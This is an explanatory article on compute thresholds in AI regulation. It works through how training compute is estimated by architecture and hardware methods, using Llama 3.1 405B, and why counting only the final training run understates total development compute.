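# Compute thresholds in AI regulation: the final training run as a lower bound on total development compute

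## What is a compute threshold, and how is training compute calculated?

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or regulation. A developer who uses more operations than that to train an AI model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model or reporting serious incidents. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI processor rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

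Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A single A100 GPU would need roughly a thousand years to perform that much computation. This threshold still applies. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

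Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of compute pose little concern, while some trained with little could do serious harm. They defend thresholds as an initial filter. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model yet to test, and the regulator can then ask for evaluations of models above the threshold. They think these evaluations, not the FLOP count, should determine which safeguards a model needs.

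### One model from first experiments to release

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its development at length. The model has 405 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments.

Work began well before the main training run. Meta's engineers filtered web pages with small classifiers, some of them trained on labels produced by an older model, Llama 2. They then trained a series of small models, with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, and fitted a curve to the results. For a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the curve suggested a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta chose. Even the largest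 of the small budgets was less than a three-thousandth of the final one. Other small runs compared mixtures of training data. To judge a new dataset, the team took a half-trained model of 8 billion parameters and finished its training on 40 billion tokens that included the new material. These runs informed the design of the released model, but none of the small models' parameters went into it.

Next, in pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token. Most of this training used passages of 8,192 tokens. In a later stage of about 800 billion tokens, the engineers lengthened the passages in six steps until the model could handle 128,000 tokens at once.

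Post-training turned this text predictor into an assistant over six rounds. People compared pairs of answers, and the engineers used their judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers. The latest version of the assistant then typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. The engineers fine-tuned the language model on these best answers and on other synthetic data (training data generated by a model), then adjusted it further towards the answers people had preferred. They also took a copy of the model from the pre-training run, trained it on another trillion tokens of mostly code, and used this "code expert" to help collect and generate coding examples. At each stage, they averaged the weights of several versions of the model.

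The amount of compute used for Llama 3.1 405B depends on how much of this history one counts. Final-run compute (F) covers only the final training run, meaning the pre-training and post-training that produced the released weights. If a developer averages several fine-tuned versions, F includes the training of each version, since each contributes to the released weights. Cumulative training compute (C) is the quantity used in EU law. It includes F and other compute meant to enhance the model's capabilities, such as the generation of private synthetic data, but excludes experiments that only informed the engineers. Total development compute (T) includes every operation spent on developing the model.

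| Work on Llama 3.1 405B | F | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-model and data-mix experiments | no | no | yes |
| Pre-training, including the long-context stage | yes | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning behind the released weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, discarded answers included | no | yes | yes |
| Training the reward model and the code expert | no | no | yes |
| Evaluation and safety testing | no | no | yes |

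F is therefore a lower bound on T. Pre-training accounts for most of F in this case. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of pre-training, though they had to guess the batch size and counted a single pass of some 9,000 steps. Training the code expert may have taken more compute than the fine-tuning. If the expert had the full 405 billion parameters, its extra trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, none of which is included in F.

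### Counting from the architecture

Nobody tallies operations one at a time. Developers estimate them, and one way is to work from the model's design.

A language model consists mostly of large tables of parameters. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction. Training then requires a backward pass, which traces the error in the prediction back through the model. For each parameter the chip now has two things to work out: how the error would change if the parameter changed, which it needs for the update, and how the error would change if the input changed, which it needs to carry the calculation back to the previous layer. Each takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter. Two and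 four make six, and for a model with P parameters and D training tokens:

F ≈ 6 × P × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this estimate to relate compute to performance in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses the same arithmetic, and *ScAn-Bench* still used the factor of 6 in September 2026. Most papers write the result as C, but they don't mean the EU's cumulative quantity. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta published.

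Model size and the amount of training data count equally in this calculation, so a small model can require more compute than a larger one if it is trained on much more data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked examples of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and a model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

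The formula omits the compute for attention, the operation in which a transformer (the design behind most current language models) compares each token with the tokens before it. These comparisons use no parameters of their own, and the compute they need grows with the context length, the amount of text that the model processes at once. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, derives the extra training compute per token as 6 × S × d × L, where S is the context length, d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) and L is the number of layers. In a transformer of standard proportions, P is about 12 × L × d², so attention increases the formula's 6P by a fraction S/(12d). This is why Kaplan and colleagues made their estimate conditional on the width being much greater than one-twelfth of the context length.

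Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Attention adds about 4 percent to the computation per token at 8,192 tokens of context, and about 67 percent at 131,072 tokens. Only about 5 percent of the training tokens came in the long-context stage, so the total rises modestly, to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues got 4.06 × 10^25 from their own detailed count and concluded that the simple formula, 6PD, is good enough in most cases. It would not be good enough for a small model trained mainly on very long texts. With the 32 layers and width of 4,096 of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, attention at 131,072 tokens takes twice as much computation as everything else, and 6PD would count less than a third of the total. A provider relying on the Commission's guidelines could overlook this, because a footnote there compares one-twelfth of the context length with the number of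 parameters instead of the width, and a model with a billion parameters passes that test at any context length now in use.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many groups of parameters, so P in the formula should count only the parameters active on each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, using the full 600 billion makes the estimate fifteen times too high. The GPT-3 paper includes an early correction of this kind for T5, a model in which each token passes through half of the parameters. Convolutional image models apply the same parameters repeatedly across an image, so a parameter count underestimates their compute.

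Smaller discrepancies come from the embedding table, where the model looks up the numbers that represent each token. A lookup takes almost no compute, but the table's entries count as parameters. The table makes up about half a percent of the parameters in the 405-billion-parameter Llama and more than 6 percent in the 8-billion version. Whether embeddings are counted can distort research on small models, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes, but it hardly matters at the scale of the legal thresholds.

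A more serious failure occurs when most of the compute goes to generating the model's own training data. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about 2P operations. If a developer generates thirty answers of equal length and trains on the best one, generation takes 60P operations for every token kept, and training on that token takes 6P. Erben and colleagues discuss the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it.

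### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by the peak speed of each chip, and by utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the workload achieved:

Compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation falls well short of 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range for language models. Meta's engineers reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, depending on the stage of training.

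Meta reported in its model card that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, so the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP if they had run at peak speed throughout. Utilisation was 41 percent for most of the run, and applying that figure to the whole run gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 19 percent more than the 3.8 × 10^25 from the architecture method.

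Attention explains part of the difference, since it takes up chip time but is not counted in 6PD. Idle time probably explains much of the rest. Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and reported that useful training filled "higher than 90%" of the elapsed time. If the chip-hours include the lost time, subtracting a tenth reduces 4.5 × 10^25 to 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed architecture count. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the 90 percent is a lower bound and the chip-hours may also cover post-training.

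The two methods are also not fully independent. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the FLOP that a training step should need, given the model's architecture, by the FLOP the chips could have performed in the same time at peak speed. Any convention used in the architecture count therefore carries over into the hardware count. For example, NVIDIA's figure for Llama 3.1 405B works out at 2.65 × 10^12 FLOP per token, 9 percent above 6P. Counting attention between all pairs of tokens, rather than only between each token and earlier ones, gives about the same result.

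Using the wrong peak speed can cause larger errors. An H100 reaches 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in an 8-bit format, twice its 16-bit speed, so a developer who trained in 8 bits but used the 16-bit peak speed in the calculation would report half the true number of operations. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. For chips that run several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which is more likely to overcount than undercount.

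When utilisation is unknown, the estimate depends on an assumed value. In one worked example in its guidelines, the Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation for a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At Llama's 41 percent, the same hours would give 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulators. It is simple, it captures generation and search as readily as ordinary training, and a developer can use it without disclosing the size of the model or its dataset. But it counts everything the chips did during the measured period. If a developer trains the released model and runs side experiments on the same chips, it can't separate F from T using total chip-hours alone, whereas an architecture count can assign FLOP to each stage. The EU's quantity C includes some activities and excludes others, so a developer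 who relies on hardware records has to keep separate records for each activity.

### What a 30 percent error does near 10^25

The Commission lets providers use any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. The estimates above for Llama 3.1 405B range from 3.8 to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even with 30 percent taken off the lowest or added to the highest, the model stays above the EU threshold and below 10^26.

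The tolerance matters when a reported figure is close to the threshold. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that figure is below the threshold, but the true one may be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Only a reported figure under about 7.7 × 10^24 or over about 1.43 × 10^25 settles whether the model exceeds the threshold.

For Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's middle-sized model, the choice of method can decide whether the estimate crosses the threshold. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, 6PD gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and including attention might bring this to about 7 × 10^24. Meta's model card lists 7.0 million H100-hours, which at the larger model's 41 percent utilisation comes to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The 70B model may well have run at a lower utilisation, or its hours may include work outside the final run. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy from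 the published numbers, though Meta presumably could from its internal records.

Gaps of this size are common. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates from the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is outside the Commission's tolerance. They proposed that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product). For Llama 3.1 70B, the geometric mean of 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.02 × 10^25 is 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold but within 30 percent of it.

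Heim and Koessler argue that such differences are not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer's models would pass through the uncertain range, from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, in between five and six months. The choice of method therefore matters little for companies at the frontier, whose next model will clear the threshold by any method. It matters more for a company that keeps training models of about 10^25 FLOP, since it may determine each time whether the presumption of systemic risk applies.

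## Why is the final training run the figure that gets counted?

Researchers were estimating the compute of individual training runs well before any law mentioned it, because they wanted to know how fast AI was growing. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. They found that training compute had increased 300,000-fold and was doubling every 3.4 months. They tracked compute per model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because they thought it the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were. A developer's total capacity was a weaker guide because engineers could spread one training run over only a limited number of chips.

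Amodei and Hernandez already used both the architecture method and the hardware method. For AlexNet, the first gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and the second 5.0 × 10^17. But they sometimes counted more than the final run. For Neural Architecture Search, in which software proposes many network designs and trains each one to see how well it works, they counted all 12,800 candidate networks. The total was 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, while a single candidate took about 1.5 × 10^17.

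Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, applied a stricter rule and recorded only the final training run for each of 123 notable systems. Where a paper gave no compute figure, they estimated it with OpenAI's methods. They explained that developers often train a system several times to choose settings such as the number of layers, but often leave this out of their papers. Epoch AI's database grew out of this work. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) quotes Epoch's summary, which attributes the choice "primarily" to "measurability". It also quotes a second reason from Epoch's guide to estimating compute, which is that anyone reproducing a model has to repeat the pre-training and fine-tuning of the final design but can skip the trial runs.

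The convention therefore began largely because data was missing. Sevilla and colleagues worked from published papers and could record only what developers had disclosed. A regulator can require developers to disclose more, so difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason for a law to count only the final run than it was for a database.

The figure reached policy within about a year. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft suggested that compute might be the best option then available. Executive Order 14110 followed in October 2023 and, according to Pistillo and colleagues, set the first compute threshold in force. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations that summer, but the governor vetoed it. Some people worked on both the data and the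 policy. Lennart Heim, for example, co-wrote the 2022 paper on compute trends, the article by Pistillo and colleagues, and, with Leonie Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*.

### What the final run offers a regulator

Pistillo and colleagues list six reasons for regulating by training compute. It corresponds to performance, no one can train a model without it, and it is an objective quantity. Developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Large amounts are expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Several of these reasons would apply to any measure of compute, including total development compute (T), but others favour the final run in particular.

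The link to performance comes from scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token. In the work by Kaplan and colleagues, loss falls as a small power of the compute used, provided that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data:

Loss ∝ F^(−0.05)

With this exponent, ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11 percent. The F in the equation is the compute of a single pre-training run. It excludes compute used for experiments, even though experiments may help engineers find a better design and so shift the whole curve. A regulator who wants to use the published scaling laws therefore needs F rather than T.

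Developers also know the final training run's compute in advance. Heim and Koessler point out that the largest runs occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies calculate the compute before they commit the money. A rule based on this figure can then take effect during training, for instance by requiring protection against theft of the weights. Total development compute is harder to plan because nobody knows beforehand how many experiments will fail.

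Outsiders can estimate the compute used in the final run if they know the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, or the chip-hours, but they can rarely estimate the compute used in experiments. According to Heim and Koessler, cloud companies that rent out the chips could also check a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data. No regulator has arranged such a check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves.

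Some developers still publish enough to allow an independent estimate. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, reports training compute by the hardware method in the European Commission's guidelines. Its figure includes 32 chips that ran throughout each stage of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries out answers and learns from their scores) solely to host the language model that judged the answers. An outsider who applied 6PD to the trained model would have missed these chips. For the best-known models, outsiders often lack even the inputs to 6PD. For example, OpenAI did not disclose the compute for its reasoning model o1, and the estimates for it later in this section are guesses.

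A final run also belongs to one identifiable model, and regulators need a specific model to attach duties to. Experiments are harder to assign to one model because a test of a new data mixture can inform a whole family of models, and a failed design may teach engineers something they use two years later. To count this compute, a regulator would need a rule for dividing it among the models that benefited.

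Heim and Koessler add that training runs that use more compute cost more. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, at a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call optimistic. At the same price, the 7.0 million chip-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 70B, a model close to the EU threshold, would have cost $12.6 million. Most university laboratories could not afford even $7 million, and these figures exclude staff and experiments. The protection for small developers weakens over time, though. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of AI computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so a run that costs $7 million now would cost less than $2 million in five years.

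### Should post-training count?

Writers define "training compute" differently. Epoch adds pre-training and post-training together, which matches final-run compute (F). Pistillo and colleagues use the term for the final pre-training run alone, and Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators do the same. This narrower definition differs from the EU's, which uses cumulative compute (C), a quantity even broader than F.

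Heim and Koessler give three arguments for leaving fine-tuning out of the count. First, they see no empirical basis for a threshold on pre-training and fine-tuning compute combined, because scaling laws describe performance as a function of pre-training compute. Second, fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. The highest share that they knew of was about 14 percent, except for a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Third, developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and other companies that build on the model do much of this work. If each version had to be measured again, and perhaps reported and tested again, the burden would be heavy and many more companies would fall under the rules.

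They acknowledge that post-training matters, citing a 2023 review by Tom Davidson and colleagues which found that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. They propose accounting for these gains outside the compute count. A regulator can consider them when setting the threshold, and evaluators should apply fine-tuning and other enhancements before testing a model, to bring out everything it can do. Evaluators would repeat the tests periodically and whenever a developer introduces a new family of models.

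When Heim and Koessler wrote this in 2024, the choice made little difference to most compute totals, including Llama 3.1 405B's. The practical argument still holds for companies that adapt someone else's model. But the argument from size depended on how developers trained models at the time, and their methods changed within months.

### How well does compute predict capability?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with about a twentieth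 of the parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39 percent to 77 percent in two years.

These comparisons cover only model size, but training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Falcon 180B has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Llama was trained on about 15 trillion. By the 6PD estimate, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times as much as Llama's 7.2 × 10^23. Llama also came out about seven months later, with better data and methods. The example still supports Hooker, since the model trained with less compute performed better. But it shows only that compute can misrank models that differ by a factor of about five, which is a smaller failure than the parameter counts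 suggest. Both models are also below 10^25 FLOP.

She also has a more fundamental criticism of scaling laws. Researchers have shown that the laws hold for pre-training loss, but regulators care about loss only as an indication of what a model can do. Performance on actual tasks often changes irregularly as models grow. Some abilities appear suddenly, and performance on a few tasks gets worse. Researchers also fit many of these curves to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training another model. Setting a threshold requires predicting far beyond the existing data, where small errors in the curve have the largest effect.

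Prediction does work for some tasks. Hooker herself cites code generation, where performance has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute. Meta's engineers used much smaller runs to forecast Llama 3.1 405B's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the finished model did only slightly better than predicted. But they knew in advance which test they wanted to predict. Nobody has an equally good curve for the ability to help design a weapon, and the laws do not specify which abilities are expected to appear at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. According to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based partly on Hooker's essay, the EU threshold was simply meant to approximate the compute used for the most advanced models of the time, whose capabilities regulators did not yet understand well.

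Even a perfect prediction of a model's capability would not fully predict its risk. Hooker notes that a compute threshold does not distinguish between two models that use the same compute when only one has gone through safety training. Heim and Koessler largely agree. They write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. They call compute a "very crude proxy", citing Hooker.

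Heim and Koessler think that even a crude measure can serve as a first filter, as long as the duties it triggers are provisional and fairly cheap to meet. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, although some platforms of that size may be harmless. Cohere's primer counters that thresholds in fields such as medicine, like the one for low birth weight, have worked because clear evidence connects the measure with the harm.

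If a threshold is only a first filter, the developer of a harmless model above it has to go through some evaluations, but a dangerous model below it may get no special scrutiny. Later evaluations cannot correct that second error, because no one is required to carry them out. Hooker's objection therefore still largely applies where capable models need little compute. Supporters of thresholds reply that this is rare at the frontier. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary written when GPT-4 was among the best models, concedes that small models sometimes win but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute.

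### Reasoning models and deployment tools

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made that answer harder to defend. It is a reasoning model, which means its developers trained it further, largely with reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. A 2025 joint essay from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff compares it with GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent, and o1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. The essay estimates that the reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4o.

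Under the scaling law above, 10 percent more pre-training compute would reduce the loss by about half a percent. The writers likewise think that GPT-4o would hardly have improved if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pre-training. Adding pre-training and post-training compute together weights every operation equally, so o1 would look like almost the same model as GPT-4o by that total.

The comparison has weaknesses, which the paper partly acknowledges. It is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and the figure of 10 percent is the paper's best guess. The gain in scores also reflects both o1's extra training and its use of far more computation on each question, so the effect of the training FLOP alone must be smaller.

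DeepSeek's R1-Zero allows a cleaner comparison because its starting model is known. The same essay reports that R1-Zero solved 10 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, when reinforcement learning began, and 71 percent after 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training. DeepSeek has published the base model V3's active parameters (37 billion) and training tokens (14.8 trillion), so 6PD gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. Adding a fifth brings the total to roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. R1-Zero also learned to write longer answers during reinforcement learning, so some of its gain, too, depends on extra computation when the model is used.

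These results undermine the argument that post-training is too small to matter. According to the Epoch and DeepMind writers, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Compute for reasoning training then grew about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reasoning training that started at 1 percent of the total would overtake pre-training in less than a year. Its growth would then have to slow because it would be using most of the budget. The writers expected it to soon make up most of the training compute in frontier models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done so by 2026, because estimating the share requires figures for both stages.

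Some proposed rules now treat post-training separately. California's vetoed bill set a limit for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name thresholds. One of these four would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. With a separate limit, drafters don't have to assume that an operation in post-training adds the same capability as one in pre-training, but they still have to decide how much more it adds.

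No count of training compute, however broad, captures what happens after release. The Epoch and DeepMind paper gives the example of Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's Claude models to programming tools and other software, making them far more capable at programming than they are alone. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also does considerably better with tools than without them. Hooker similarly argues that a model that can look up current research before answering may present a biological risk that its training data did not, even though adding this access requires almost no training compute.

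Users can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP and a single use of it 3 × 10^11, so a user could multiply the computation for an important question many times over and still use far less than training did. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra computation might let a model below a threshold match models above it. The paper adds that performance tends to plateau, and that a model of GPT-4's level might gain little from 100,000 times the usual computation until researchers find better ways to use it.

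A regulator could try to count computation at the time of use toward the threshold, but the amount depends on the user as well as the model. The same weights might fall below the threshold when one company uses them and above it when another does, and the developer could not know the figure before release. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold regimes attaches a duty to this computation. It concludes, much as Heim and Koessler do, that training compute is useful for a first screening of models and that other rules have to deal with what people do with them.

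### Do the best models still have the largest training runs?

A compute threshold can work as a filter even if training compute tracks capability only roughly, as long as the most capable models fall above the threshold. For most of the history of large language models, it was safe to assume they would. OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each full generation of GPT as for the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), its final run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding.

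Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training that uses the new techniques. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and the saving comes from pre-training, which is the part that scaling laws describe.

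OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, and that competition from Anthropic and others pushed it to release a smaller model sooner. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and larger runs to return with GPT-6, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

The pattern was not limited to one company. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies. This contradicts Transformer's claim that the leading models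 are consistently those with the most compute.

It is less of a problem for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so models with up to three times as much would fall between the EU threshold and the American order's threshold of 10^26. The EU would have presumed that these models carried systemic risk, but the American order might not have covered them, even if it had remained in force.

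A lower threshold covers more of the capable models, but it also covers many others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A regulator who keeps the 10^25 threshold to include efficient models such as o3 will therefore have about twice as many models to examine, and R1-Zero would still fall below it.

GPT-5 also shows that F and T can move in opposite directions. Epoch's claim about GPT-5's training compute covers only the final run. Epoch thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. These figures are uncertain because they come from press reports of OpenAI's projections, and they cover all of the company's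 models. If Epoch is right, a regulator who looked only at final runs would have thought OpenAI was scaling back in 2025, when its spending on development compute was projected to nearly double.

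## How much larger is total development compute than the final run?

Final-run compute (F) leaves out more than the small-model experiments, helper models, evaluation and synthetic data in the Llama 3.1 example. Engineers also run hyperparameter searches. They train the same design many times with different settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and keep the settings that work best. Some large runs fail because the loss starts to climb and doesn't come back down. Companies never release some finished models because the results disappoint them. Research teams also try out ideas with no particular model in mind, and many of these produce nothing useful.

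F includes only part of the compute used in a restarted run. If a crash wipes out six hours of training, the engineers reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat those hours. Only the second attempt contributes to the released weights, so F includes the six hours once, while total development compute (T) includes them twice. Such crashes add little to T. Meta's engineers, for example, lost less than a tenth of the elapsed time to interruptions. Abandoning a design adds far more. If a team gives up on a full-size run at the halfway point and starts again with a new design, the abandoned run adds half of F to T.

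Developers rarely publish figures for the compute they use outside the final run. The available evidence comes from financial accounts, which give company-wide spending on compute, and from a few projects whose engineers described their experiments in some detail.

### What company accounts show

Epoch AI made an early estimate of this kind for OpenAI's 2024 spending. It relied on press reports about documents OpenAI shared with investors in September of that year, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research figure spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch assumed this meant two years and doubled the $1 billion to get the amount actually spent in 2024, which brought the total for research and development (R&D) to $5 billion.

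Epoch then estimated what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final runs of the models that OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, Epoch worked from the size of the data centre and assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. For others, including GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, Epoch estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. Together, the final runs took about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending.

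The accounting assumption makes some difference. The share would have been 12 percent if Epoch had used the $1 billion for research without adjustment, and 8 percent if it had used a three-year period. The uncertainty about GPT-4.5 is greater. With the highest number of chips, the longest duration and the highest price, its final run would have cost $1.2 billion. That is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that most of the money went elsewhere.

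Final runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers much smaller than OpenAI. Both companies disclosed this spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used the disclosures to repeat Epoch's analysis in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They found that final runs took 22.6 percent of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute and 12.3 percent of the $216 million Z.ai spent.

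A company pays for computation months before it releases the resulting model. Denain and Wu therefore compared each company's spending over a year with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025.

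Neither company published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the FLOP estimates in Epoch's database:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part before the price gives the number of chip-hours. For the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, the peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu didn't know the true utilisation or price, so they assumed utilisation was probably between 15 and 35 percent for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and the price was probably between $1.50 and $3. The same run would cost $1.2 million at 35 percent utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $5.6 million at 15 percent and $3.

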